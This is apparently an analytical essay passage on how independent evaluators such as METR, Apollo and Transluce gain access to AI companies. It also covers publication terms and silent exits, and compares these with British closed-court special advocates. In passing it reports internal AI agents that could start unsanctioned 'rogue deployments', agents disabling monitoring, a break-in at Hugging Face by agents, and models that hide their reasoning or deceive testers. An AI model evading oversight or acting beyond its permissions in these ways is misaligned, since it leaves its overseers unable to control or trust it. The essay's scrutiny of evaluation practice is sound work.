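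None of this shows that o3's score was false. Epoch's lead mathematician thought it was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until testing the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, and one contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying dozens of experimental models on the problems and developing the ones that do best. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided o3's development.

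In December, though, people who read about the score did not know to ask any of these questions, because OpenAI's access was a deep secret. The secrecy also kept the mathematicians from choosing whether to write problems that could help an AI company improve its models. Some might have refused, particularly if they thought their work was helping the public watch for dangerous models.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work. It also began preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any such agreement with industry. The page lists OpenAI as a client for the original benchmark and for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. It may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000.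 It gives sums for most grants but not for work commissioned by companies, so readers can't tell from it how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested asking Epoch whether it had any other undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An honest organisation would lose very little by answering. Even "can't reply" would turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because people would then know that Epoch was withholding something under a contract.

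### The four-company report

METR negotiated better terms for a much larger project in 2026, examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents those companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

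The project had four steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

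The companies had no right to approve the public report, so none of them could stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. This was a clear improvement on the GPT-5 terms. METR sent the companies the draft to notify them and made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information.

Each company could still withhold the evidence for a conclusion. Suppose a company's agents had repeatedly switched off its monitoring software. METR could conclude that monitoring in the industry was weak, but if the company refused to release the incidents, readers would have to take METR's word for it. Companies could also have METR anonymize facts about them. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. It removed several interesting supporting details without telling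 readers.

METR was unusually frank that it had accepted these terms because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that this dependence had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It seldom contested a redaction and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant to the main assessment.

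A careful editor would also cut a poorly supported, irrelevant claim. But if METR cut weak criticism and kept equally weak praise, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence warranted, even if every sentence were true. METR did not say whether it had left out any praise for the same reasons.

The lack of comparisons is a larger loss for outsiders. A hospital choosing a supplier, or a legislator deciding which company to question, would want to know whether one of the four was much worse at monitoring its agents than the others. When a finding covers all four together, readers can't tell which company to criticize or credit, so neither the worst nor the best has much reason to improve before the next report.

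### An evaluator that needs an invitation

METR's caution had little to do with money. METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free use of their models. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funds. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has since tightened its rules and, according to its *Why donate?* page, no longer accepts any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

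METR has also become much richer. In October 2024 it received about $17 million through a group of philanthropists, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later METR (2025) was asking donors for around $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. It raised far more than that, $71 million, in the six months to August 2026.

But the $71 million does not give METR access to OpenAI's unreleased models. METR can approach another foundation if one withdraws its support, but only OpenAI can grant that access. The money may even make METR more dependent on AI companies. METR said the new funds would pay for risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents, most of which would go much better with a company's cooperation. If the companies stopped granting access, METR could not do this work properly even with the funding.

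Donors also create pressure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, called the four-company study "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks" from AI development so far. That may well be true, but the *Progress Report* did not mention that a company could have left the study without anyone knowing. The UK AI Security Institute is also a METR donor, so if METR carries out the review of the July hacking incident that the institute said it wanted, METR will be judging an organisation that has helped fund its work.

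A commenter on METR's summary of the four-company study wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was probably true in early 2026. It may be less true now, because companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors and few organisations have METR's experience. Anthropic also gave METR deeper access in August, three months after METR's harshest review of the company's work. This is good evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a company, but it is weaker evidence about the other three companies, which may be less tolerant. METR had to set its terms for the study before it knew how any of the four would react.

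### Leaving without a trace

The most damaging term in the four-company study was the *silent exit*, which let a company withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the first of its non-public facts for publication. METR had written the private reports by then, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to appear in the study.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects what readers learn. Suppose there are 100 AI companies, and 20 of them have serious safety problems. METR invites half of each group, so it examines 10 companies with serious problems and 40 without. After reading their private reports, five of the 10 with serious problems withdraw. Two of the other 40 also withdraw, for innocent reasons such as a staff shortage.

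If METR announces the withdrawals, readers know which seven companies left. Five of the seven have serious problems, so a reader should put the chance for each at 71%. If the companies leave silently, readers can't tell them from the 50 that METR never invited. Of these 57 absent companies, 15 (26%) have serious problems, not much more than the 20% a reader would have assumed without any study. The companies that withdrew therefore avoid nearly all the suspicion they deserve. The study also makes the industry look safer than it is, because only five of the 43 companies left in it (12%) have serious problems.

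Public exits would also give a company with mediocre results a reason to stay, since people would suspect something worse if it left.

Nobody outside METR and the companies knows whether any company used the silent exit in 2026. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the study. The listing may well refer to separate work, and there is no evidence that Amazon withdrew, but the public record would look the same if it had.

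Asking METR would probably not help. Its confidentiality rules warn staff against confirming even that they do not have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion" (METR, 2026). If METR denied working with every company except one, people would infer that it was working with that one. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and they refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda". These precautions are sensible for protecting an unreleased model, but the rule against denials also protects the reputation of a company that has dropped out of a safety study.

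METR can fairly reply that letting companies leave silently may have persuaded four rivals to take part in something none of them had tried before. Without that option there might have been no study, and a company that leaves still has a private report on what to fix. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it would be much weaker for a study that governments or customers relied on as a picture of the whole industry.

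### What the October policy repairs

On 14 October 2026 METR published a new approach to risk assessment, under which it reports limits on its access and any redactions that matter to its conclusions. It applied this policy in its November review of Anthropic's risk report.

Such a policy would have fixed many of the problems with the early pilots. The people who tested GPT-4 could themselves have told the public that they had never seen the final model. The policy also improves on the GPT-5 terms, because readers would not have to ask in a comment thread which important passages are missing. An evaluator that states these limits every time is also less likely to offend a particular company, since everyone can see that it is following a general rule.

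METR still decides which redactions are important, and it does so while hoping to be invited back. A supporting detail that METR considers minor might change the mind of a specialist who knows more about the subject. METR could reduce this problem by reporting the number of redactions and the general subject of each, including those it considers trivial. It did something close to this for Anthropic's own redactions in the 2025 pilot review.

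The policy alone cannot stop companies from withdrawing silently, because METR can attach a statement about limits only to a published report. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026. Before that round starts, it could publicly name the companies it has invited and say which have accepted. Some would probably decline, so the study might cover fewer companies. But readers would know which ones had declined, and a company that left after reading its private report would have to explain why.

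## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute over publication

Shortly before METR published its new policy in October 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised evaluators far better access than any earlier contract had given them. In September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

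The break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown why access mattered. Outsiders had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI afterwards let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spend six days at the company investigating what its agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant computer systems. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR stated in its report, part of which beSpacific (2026) reproduced, that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions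 important to its conclusions. But METR's remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the way OpenAI had investigated the affair.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking AI companies to accept five conditions.

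1. The company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
2. The company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be free to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board. The company may remove material only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
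4. The company should not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator should be confident of keeping its funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce, that would benefit from better terms. Even so, their letter leaves companies a large exception. Anthropic, for example, could say that it removed evidence from METR's November assessment to protect a critical interest in intellectual property. The conditions don't specify who decides whether an interest is critical.

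Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, pay more attention to what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, including the supporting evidence and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction was material. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious disputes would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matured, to a government as a last resort.

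The follow-up report is the part of this scheme closest to public challenge. A company could still ignore a recommendation, but customers and legislators could see that it had and ask why.

### The negotiations

The companies had publicly accepted the principle of editorial freedom. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI also published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is reasonable when attackers could exploit a finding, but less so when the finding would only embarrass the company.

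The Reuters report of 13 October that the companies wanted to control publication relied on two unnamed people familiar with the private talks. One of them described two other proposals under discussion. Company employees would observe the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company would be barred from working at another at the same time.

The two companies' positions soon diverged. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's reports. It told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work, since evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the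 right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

Anonymous participants in a negotiation may talk to the press to improve their own position, so their account deserves some caution. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it kept the right to approve some reports. Its reason has some merit, because a newcomer could easily misread an unfamiliar test, but the company could correct such mistakes by commenting on a draft, as AI companies did with METR's four-company report. Because a new firm has no reputation to bargain with, it is also the kind of evaluator least able to refuse bad terms.

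### Leaks to rivals and thieves

According to Reuters, the companies worried most that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who spends months inside a company may learn which expensive experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a competitor a lot of money. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedding increases the risk, partly because evaluators on site will come across secrets they did not ask to see.

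Evaluators can also lose information accidentally. On 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March an attacker found an application on a METR researcher's personal server whose login check had been silently disabled by a fault. The attacker obtained a digital key and used about $600,000 worth of access to public models over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its own tests use models so heavily and partly because the developer had supplied the access free, so there was no bill.

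In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to the most advanced models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished test results, which by mistake included data from companies' sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes that the attackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident, but it called both near-misses and hired a security lead.

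These incidents are a good reason to limit what evaluators keep on their own computers, but not to control what they publish, because none of the information at risk was in a report. Embedding reduces the risk of theft, since evaluators can work at the company's office under its security controls and take little away. To reduce the risk that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, keeping them away from unrelated work, and requiring a waiting period before they take certain jobs.

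They also list supervision of evaluators as a possible safeguard, but this has a serious drawback if the supervisor sits in on interviews. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision in front of a colleague who may report the conversation. The ban on working at two companies is sensible for an individual, who would still know one company's secrets while working at the other. Applied to whole organisations, it would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving nobody with inside knowledge of both to compare them. METR reached agreements with both companies.

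No security measure can remove the conflict between protecting a company's secrets and explaining a model's risks. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model cheaper to build but also teaches it to hide its reasoning. The method is both a valuable secret and the explanation of the danger. An evaluator who may report only that the model hides its reasoning can warn the public, but outside scientists can't check the explanation or work out which other models have the same fault.

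### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the programme's terms, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts.

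| Assessor | What it examines | Access and scale | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Its own researchers and software, inside OpenAI | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
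| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then the monitoring system | Samples of the model at different stages, with records of its behaviour | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | One report, on released models only |

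The published terms do not let OpenAI veto a whole report by Apollo or Transluce, which matches what the company told Reuters. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control. OpenAI may ask either assessor to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo says OpenAI may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency", which is close to Thompson's condition for tolerable secrecy.

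OpenAI has something like a veto over two kinds of finding. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

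The restriction on Transluce matters more to the public, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers much more often than the released models do, it must leave that finding out of its public report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee might well act on the finding, but outsiders would have no way to object if it didn't.

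The process for disagreements about access or redactions is similar. Transluce must first raise them with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, although it can also approach the committee directly. The letter's signatories and Charnock's group wanted evaluators to be able to reach such a body. But nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can settle a dispute, so the company does not have to persuade anyone else that information should stay secret.

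The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and screens the staff Transluce sends for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Cleared reviewers have to be screened, but a company could also use screening to keep out a known critic. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it values its independence. Its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the other three assessors' findings deserve more weight as an outside check.

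### A first phase or a retreat

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who runs the company's work with outside assessors, described their access as deep and said it covered some of OpenAI researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

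Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. He suspected that OpenAI was abandoning that stronger promise, because it had presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messaging system, where much of a company's daily discussion happens.

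The critics are right that this is not the access Altman promised. The best evidence is Transluce's statement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, because an evaluator hoping for another invitation has little reason to understate what it received. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and METR had already used the forum's reporting standard in its four-company study. Companies have no binding standard, but OpenAI could have kept its promise without one.

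It is still uncertain whether OpenAI is retreating or starting cautiously. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it refused. If the next agreement still bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal models, OpenAI will find it much harder to rebut the charge that it is retreating.

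### The dismissed researchers

Six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI publicly accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures.

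The dispute appears to centre on METR. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang attributed her dismissal to OpenAI's accusation that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

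In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three dismissed researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press. They warned that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company and making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

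Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific findings. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names, and a company must be able to discipline an employee who gives away secrets. The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit outside evaluators' access. OpenAI kept working with METR but offered evaluators much less than employee-like access, though no public evidence links the dismissals to this.

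The warning about a chilling effect could be correct even if OpenAI's accusations are true. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so their easiest way to avoid trouble is to say as little as possible to any evaluator.

### Why a reviewer needs people who will talk

Evaluators depend on such conversations because they can misread records whose history they don't know. If OpenAI's monitoring system stopped working for a week, no alerts would reach the log, and an evaluator might take their absence as evidence of good behaviour. An engineer who had been there could easily correct the mistake. Von Arx told NPR that insiders "help you find your blind spots".

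Fear can keep the evaluator from hearing about the failure even if it doesn't silence every employee. Suppose ten employees know about the failure and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to the evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. If the evaluator can also talk to only three of the ten, it falls to 14%. The real chance could be even lower, because people who work together tend to fear the same things.

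OpenAI's rules for Apollo limit conversations in a similar way. Apollo's assessors can talk to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI pointed out to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but this is little use to an assessor who doesn't yet know whom to ask for.

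These rules give employees on the approved list better grounds than Korbak had for believing that the company permits the conversation. Requiring formal confirmation also protects OpenAI from a report based on an engineer's mistaken memory. But by asking OpenAI to confirm that the monitor failed, Apollo reveals that somebody mentioned the failure. If only a few approved employees knew about it, a manager could easily guess who it was.

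The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would protect evaluators against retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. OpenAI could protect those employees by stating in writing what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. An engineer who remembers a broken monitor would then know that they were allowed to mention it. OpenAI could still forbid staff to discuss, say, the design of an unreleased model.

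## Lawyers who argue on secret evidence: the British special advocates

An evaluator who finds that an AI company's monitoring system stopped working can report the failure, but has no duty to argue for the people the failure put at risk. In British courts, *special advocates* have that kind of duty. They are barristers with security clearance who read evidence the government is withholding from its opponent and then argue the opponent's side.

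### From one deportation to the civil courts

In 1990 the British government decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security. Three advisers examined the secret evidence. No lawyer represented Chahal before them, he never learned what they advised, and the home secretary was free to ignore their advice. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this review was inadequate. The judges accepted that some evidence must stay secret, but pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the government's witnesses on behalf of the person excluded from the hearing.

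The advisers who reviewed Chahal's case were in much the same position as many reviewers of AI models, who see the evidence and give an opinion that the decision-maker can disregard. The court objected that Chahal had nobody to argue for him and that the advisers had no power to decide. These objections would apply even if the advisers were competent and unbiased.

Parliament responded with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, which created a tribunal (SIAC) for such cases and allowed special advocates to appear before it. Ordinary civil claims still followed an older rule, public interest immunity, under which a secret document is excluded from the case and neither side can rely on it. The government complained that this forced it to pay to settle claims it might have defeated. In 2011 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by former Guantánamo detainees, that judges could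 not introduce secret hearings into ordinary damages claims without Parliament's approval.

The *Justice and Security Act 2013* allows a *closed material procedure*, in which the judge and a special advocate see the secret evidence but the government's opponent, the opponent's own lawyers and the public do not. Fifty special advocates opposed the change while the bill was before Parliament, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012). They accepted that the bill, which covered only national security cases, improved on the government's earlier proposals, but thought the government had still not shown that it needed the new power.

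### How a closed case runs

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, describes the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). Suppose the home secretary cancels a man's passport because she believes he trained with terrorists abroad, and he asks the High Court to overturn her decision.

1. The home secretary asks the judge to declare that the case may use a closed procedure. The judge must find that she would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
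2. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a special advocate who has passed intensive security vetting. Officials also carry out a *taint check*, which asks whether the advocate knows secrets from an earlier case that might slip out in conversation with the man.
3. The advocate talks freely with the man and his ordinary lawyers, but has not yet read the secret evidence.
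4. The government hands over the secret evidence, and the free conversation ends. The man can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge his letters. To say anything more, the advocate normally needs the court's permission, and the government sees the proposed message first and can object.
5. The advocate and the government's lawyers negotiate over how much of the evidence the man may see. The judge settles what they cannot agree.
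6. The man and his lawyers leave the courtroom for the closed hearing. The advocate questions the government's witnesses, argues the man's case and may call evidence.
7. The judge writes an open judgment, which intelligence officials check before its release. Any reasoning that would reveal secrets goes into a closed judgment, which the man may never read.

The judge has limited discretion in the negotiation over disclosure. If releasing a document would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold it, unless the right to a fair trial requires otherwise. If the judge refuses permission, the government may still withhold the document, but the judge can then restrict the government's case. Suppose the document shows that an informer changed his story, and the government withholds it to protect him. The judge can forbid the government to rely on his story or order it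 to concede the point. Ouseley found no case in which the government had withheld a document after a judge refused permission.

Unlike an ordinary barrister, a special advocate is not responsible to the person whose interests the advocate represents. That person therefore cannot dismiss an advocate who argues badly, and would probably never find out about the bad arguments.

### An alibi that nobody can ask for

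Suppose the secret evidence places the man at a training camp from 3 to 10 May, when he was actually in a hospital in Leeds. The government has told him only that he "travelled abroad for terrorist purposes", which he can deny but not disprove. He has no particular reason to mention the hospital when he meets the advocate. The advocate later reads the dates but doesn't know about the hospital, and asking the man where he was in early May might reveal that an informer had been at the camp. Together they know enough to win the case, but they can't connect the dates to the hospital stay.

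The man could send the advocate a diary of the past five years, which might well include something like a stay in hospital. The diary would help less if the evidence were a telephone call about "the wedding" that an analyst had taken for code. If the man had really been discussing his cousin's wedding, he probably wouldn't think to mention the call.

The judge can't fully correct for this. A skilled advocate can show that the informer is unreliable or that the analyst's theory is weak, but only the person excluded from the hearing knows the fact that would settle the argument.

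### The right to a gist

A *gist* is a summary of secret material detailed enough for the person affected to answer it. The European Court of Human Rights made it a requirement for some cases in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a challenge by foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court accepted that special advocates could do valuable work, but not if the detainee knew too little to give them useful instructions. It gave the example of a detainee accused of attending a training camp, who could offer an alibi or an innocent explanation if he knew the alleged place and dates.

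The court then applied this test to each detainee. It ruled that some could answer the allegations because they had learned of specific meetings and purchases. It found the procedure unfair to four others. Two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence connecting the money with terrorism was secret. The other two knew little more than which extremist groups they had supposedly joined. Even a long gist is therefore no use if it leaves out the step on which the accusation depends.

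Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling in *Secretary of State v AF (No 3)*. The case concerned control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on suspects who had not been convicted. UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* explains that all nine judges followed the Strasbourg court. The suspect need not receive every detail or all the supporting evidence, but giving him only general assertions is not enough if the case against him rests solely or decisively on secret material.

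Lord Phillips, the senior judge, gave reasons that closely match the benefits of public challenge. He said a judge can seldom be certain that a suspect's answer would have made no difference, because facts that look suspicious may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can give. He also said that if people never learn why the state has restricted them, they and their families will resent it. And he thought the public needs to see that justice is done rather than take it on trust. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because Britain had promised to obey the Strasbourg court. He thought the court's rule was too rigid, since the secret evidence is sometimes so strong that no answer could matter, and he feared the rule would destroy the system of control orders.

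The ruling did force the government to either disclose secret evidence or lift its restrictions. The special advocate Angus McCullough told Parliament in February 2010 that the government had abandoned two of the three control orders in the case and was trying to keep the third. Worthington's *Control Orders* reproduces his evidence.

According to Ouseley, however, judges have commonly held that the right to a gist does not extend to people who bring claims under the 2013 Act, because the state is not restricting their freedom. Someone who sues the government for helping foreign jailers to torture him may therefore be entitled to less information than a terrorism suspect under curfew. The suspect may have more to lose, but a judge who doesn't hear the person's explanation can be misled just as badly in either case.

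### The advocates' complaints

Special advocates have publicly criticised the system in unusual detail. In 2021, 33 of them made a joint submission to Ouseley's review. Together they had experience of every case under the Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021).

Many of the advocates' complaints, as Ouseley records them, were about how the government used its control over the process. Its lawyers tended to withhold a whole document and leave the advocate to propose which parts were harmless to disclose, so the advocate had less to discuss with the client while they could still talk freely. Taint checks could take weeks, and the results seemed "inconsistent, even capricious". The right to call evidence was "largely illusory", since an advocate had called expert witnesses in only one case.

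The special advocates also lacked staff and training, especially in Northern Ireland. In October 2012 a minister said that a searchable database of closed judgments was nearly complete, but nine years later it still did not exist. Advocates who can't find out how judges decided earlier secret cases are at a serious disadvantage, as are clients who don't know that those cases exist.

### What Ouseley found

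The law required a review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but Ouseley did not begin until February 2021 and finished that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. He had once chaired SIAC, so he knew the work first-hand, but he had also spent years running a similar system. His terms of reference let him examine how the Act was working but not whether Parliament should have passed it. The claimants' ordinary lawyers in England and Wales, who might have been his most critical witnesses, sent him nothing.

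Ouseley concluded that the Act was broadly doing what Parliament intended, and found no evidence that the government had used national security merely to hide embarrassing conduct. His best example was a challenge by Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, to the licensing of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which the group won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. He thought the victory clearly depended on secret material. Under the older rule, that material would probably have been excluded, and the court would have presumed that ministers had acted properly. A closed procedure can therefore help an outsider who never sees the evidence.

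Ouseley's most worrying finding concerned settlements. All but one of the damages claims had settled, often after the argument over disclosure but before the government had to disclose anything. By then the government's lawyers and the special advocate knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant did not. The government kept special advocates out of mediation, so the claimant had to judge an offer without an independent assessment of that evidence. Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend.

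He opposed publishing closed judgments even after they had become harmless, because the work would bring little benefit and parties might try to reopen their cases. This is hard to accept, since a claimant who lost because of a false report would have good reason to reopen the case, and without later publication outsiders can never learn how often such mistakes occur.

### The government's reply and the later figures

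The government took 18 months to respond to the 20 recommendations. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) criticized it for not consulting the special advocates during that time about how to carry them out. The Law Society Gazette reported that 25 advocates told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the most senior rank of barrister.

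The government replied the following month, just before Parliament dissolved for an election. In *Closed material procedure* (UK Government, 2024), ministers promised the database, more training and an office in Belfast. They also agreed to propose a rule letting advocates raise new grounds of challenge that they found in the secret evidence. But they insisted on a taint check for every appointment, which Ouseley had thought unnecessary, and refused to let advocates attend mediation. They argued that the talks dealt only with open matters and that an advocate might accidentally reveal secret evidence. The first argument is the weaker one, because officials who have read the secret evidence can hardly forget it when they decide how much to offer. The second is reasonable, though Ouseley had suggested that the advocate speak privately to the government's team.

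The Ministry of Justice later began listing individual cases, as Ouseley had recommended. Its *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) for the year to June 2024 includes such a list, and so does its next *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Neither contains the annex he wanted on whether special advocates were getting better support.

| Period | Applications for a closed procedure | Declarations allowing one | Declarations later revoked |
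|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to June 2018 | 54 | Most of those sought | 0 |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | 38 | 28 | 0 |
| June 2024 to June 2025 | 13 | 16, some of them on earlier applications | 0 |

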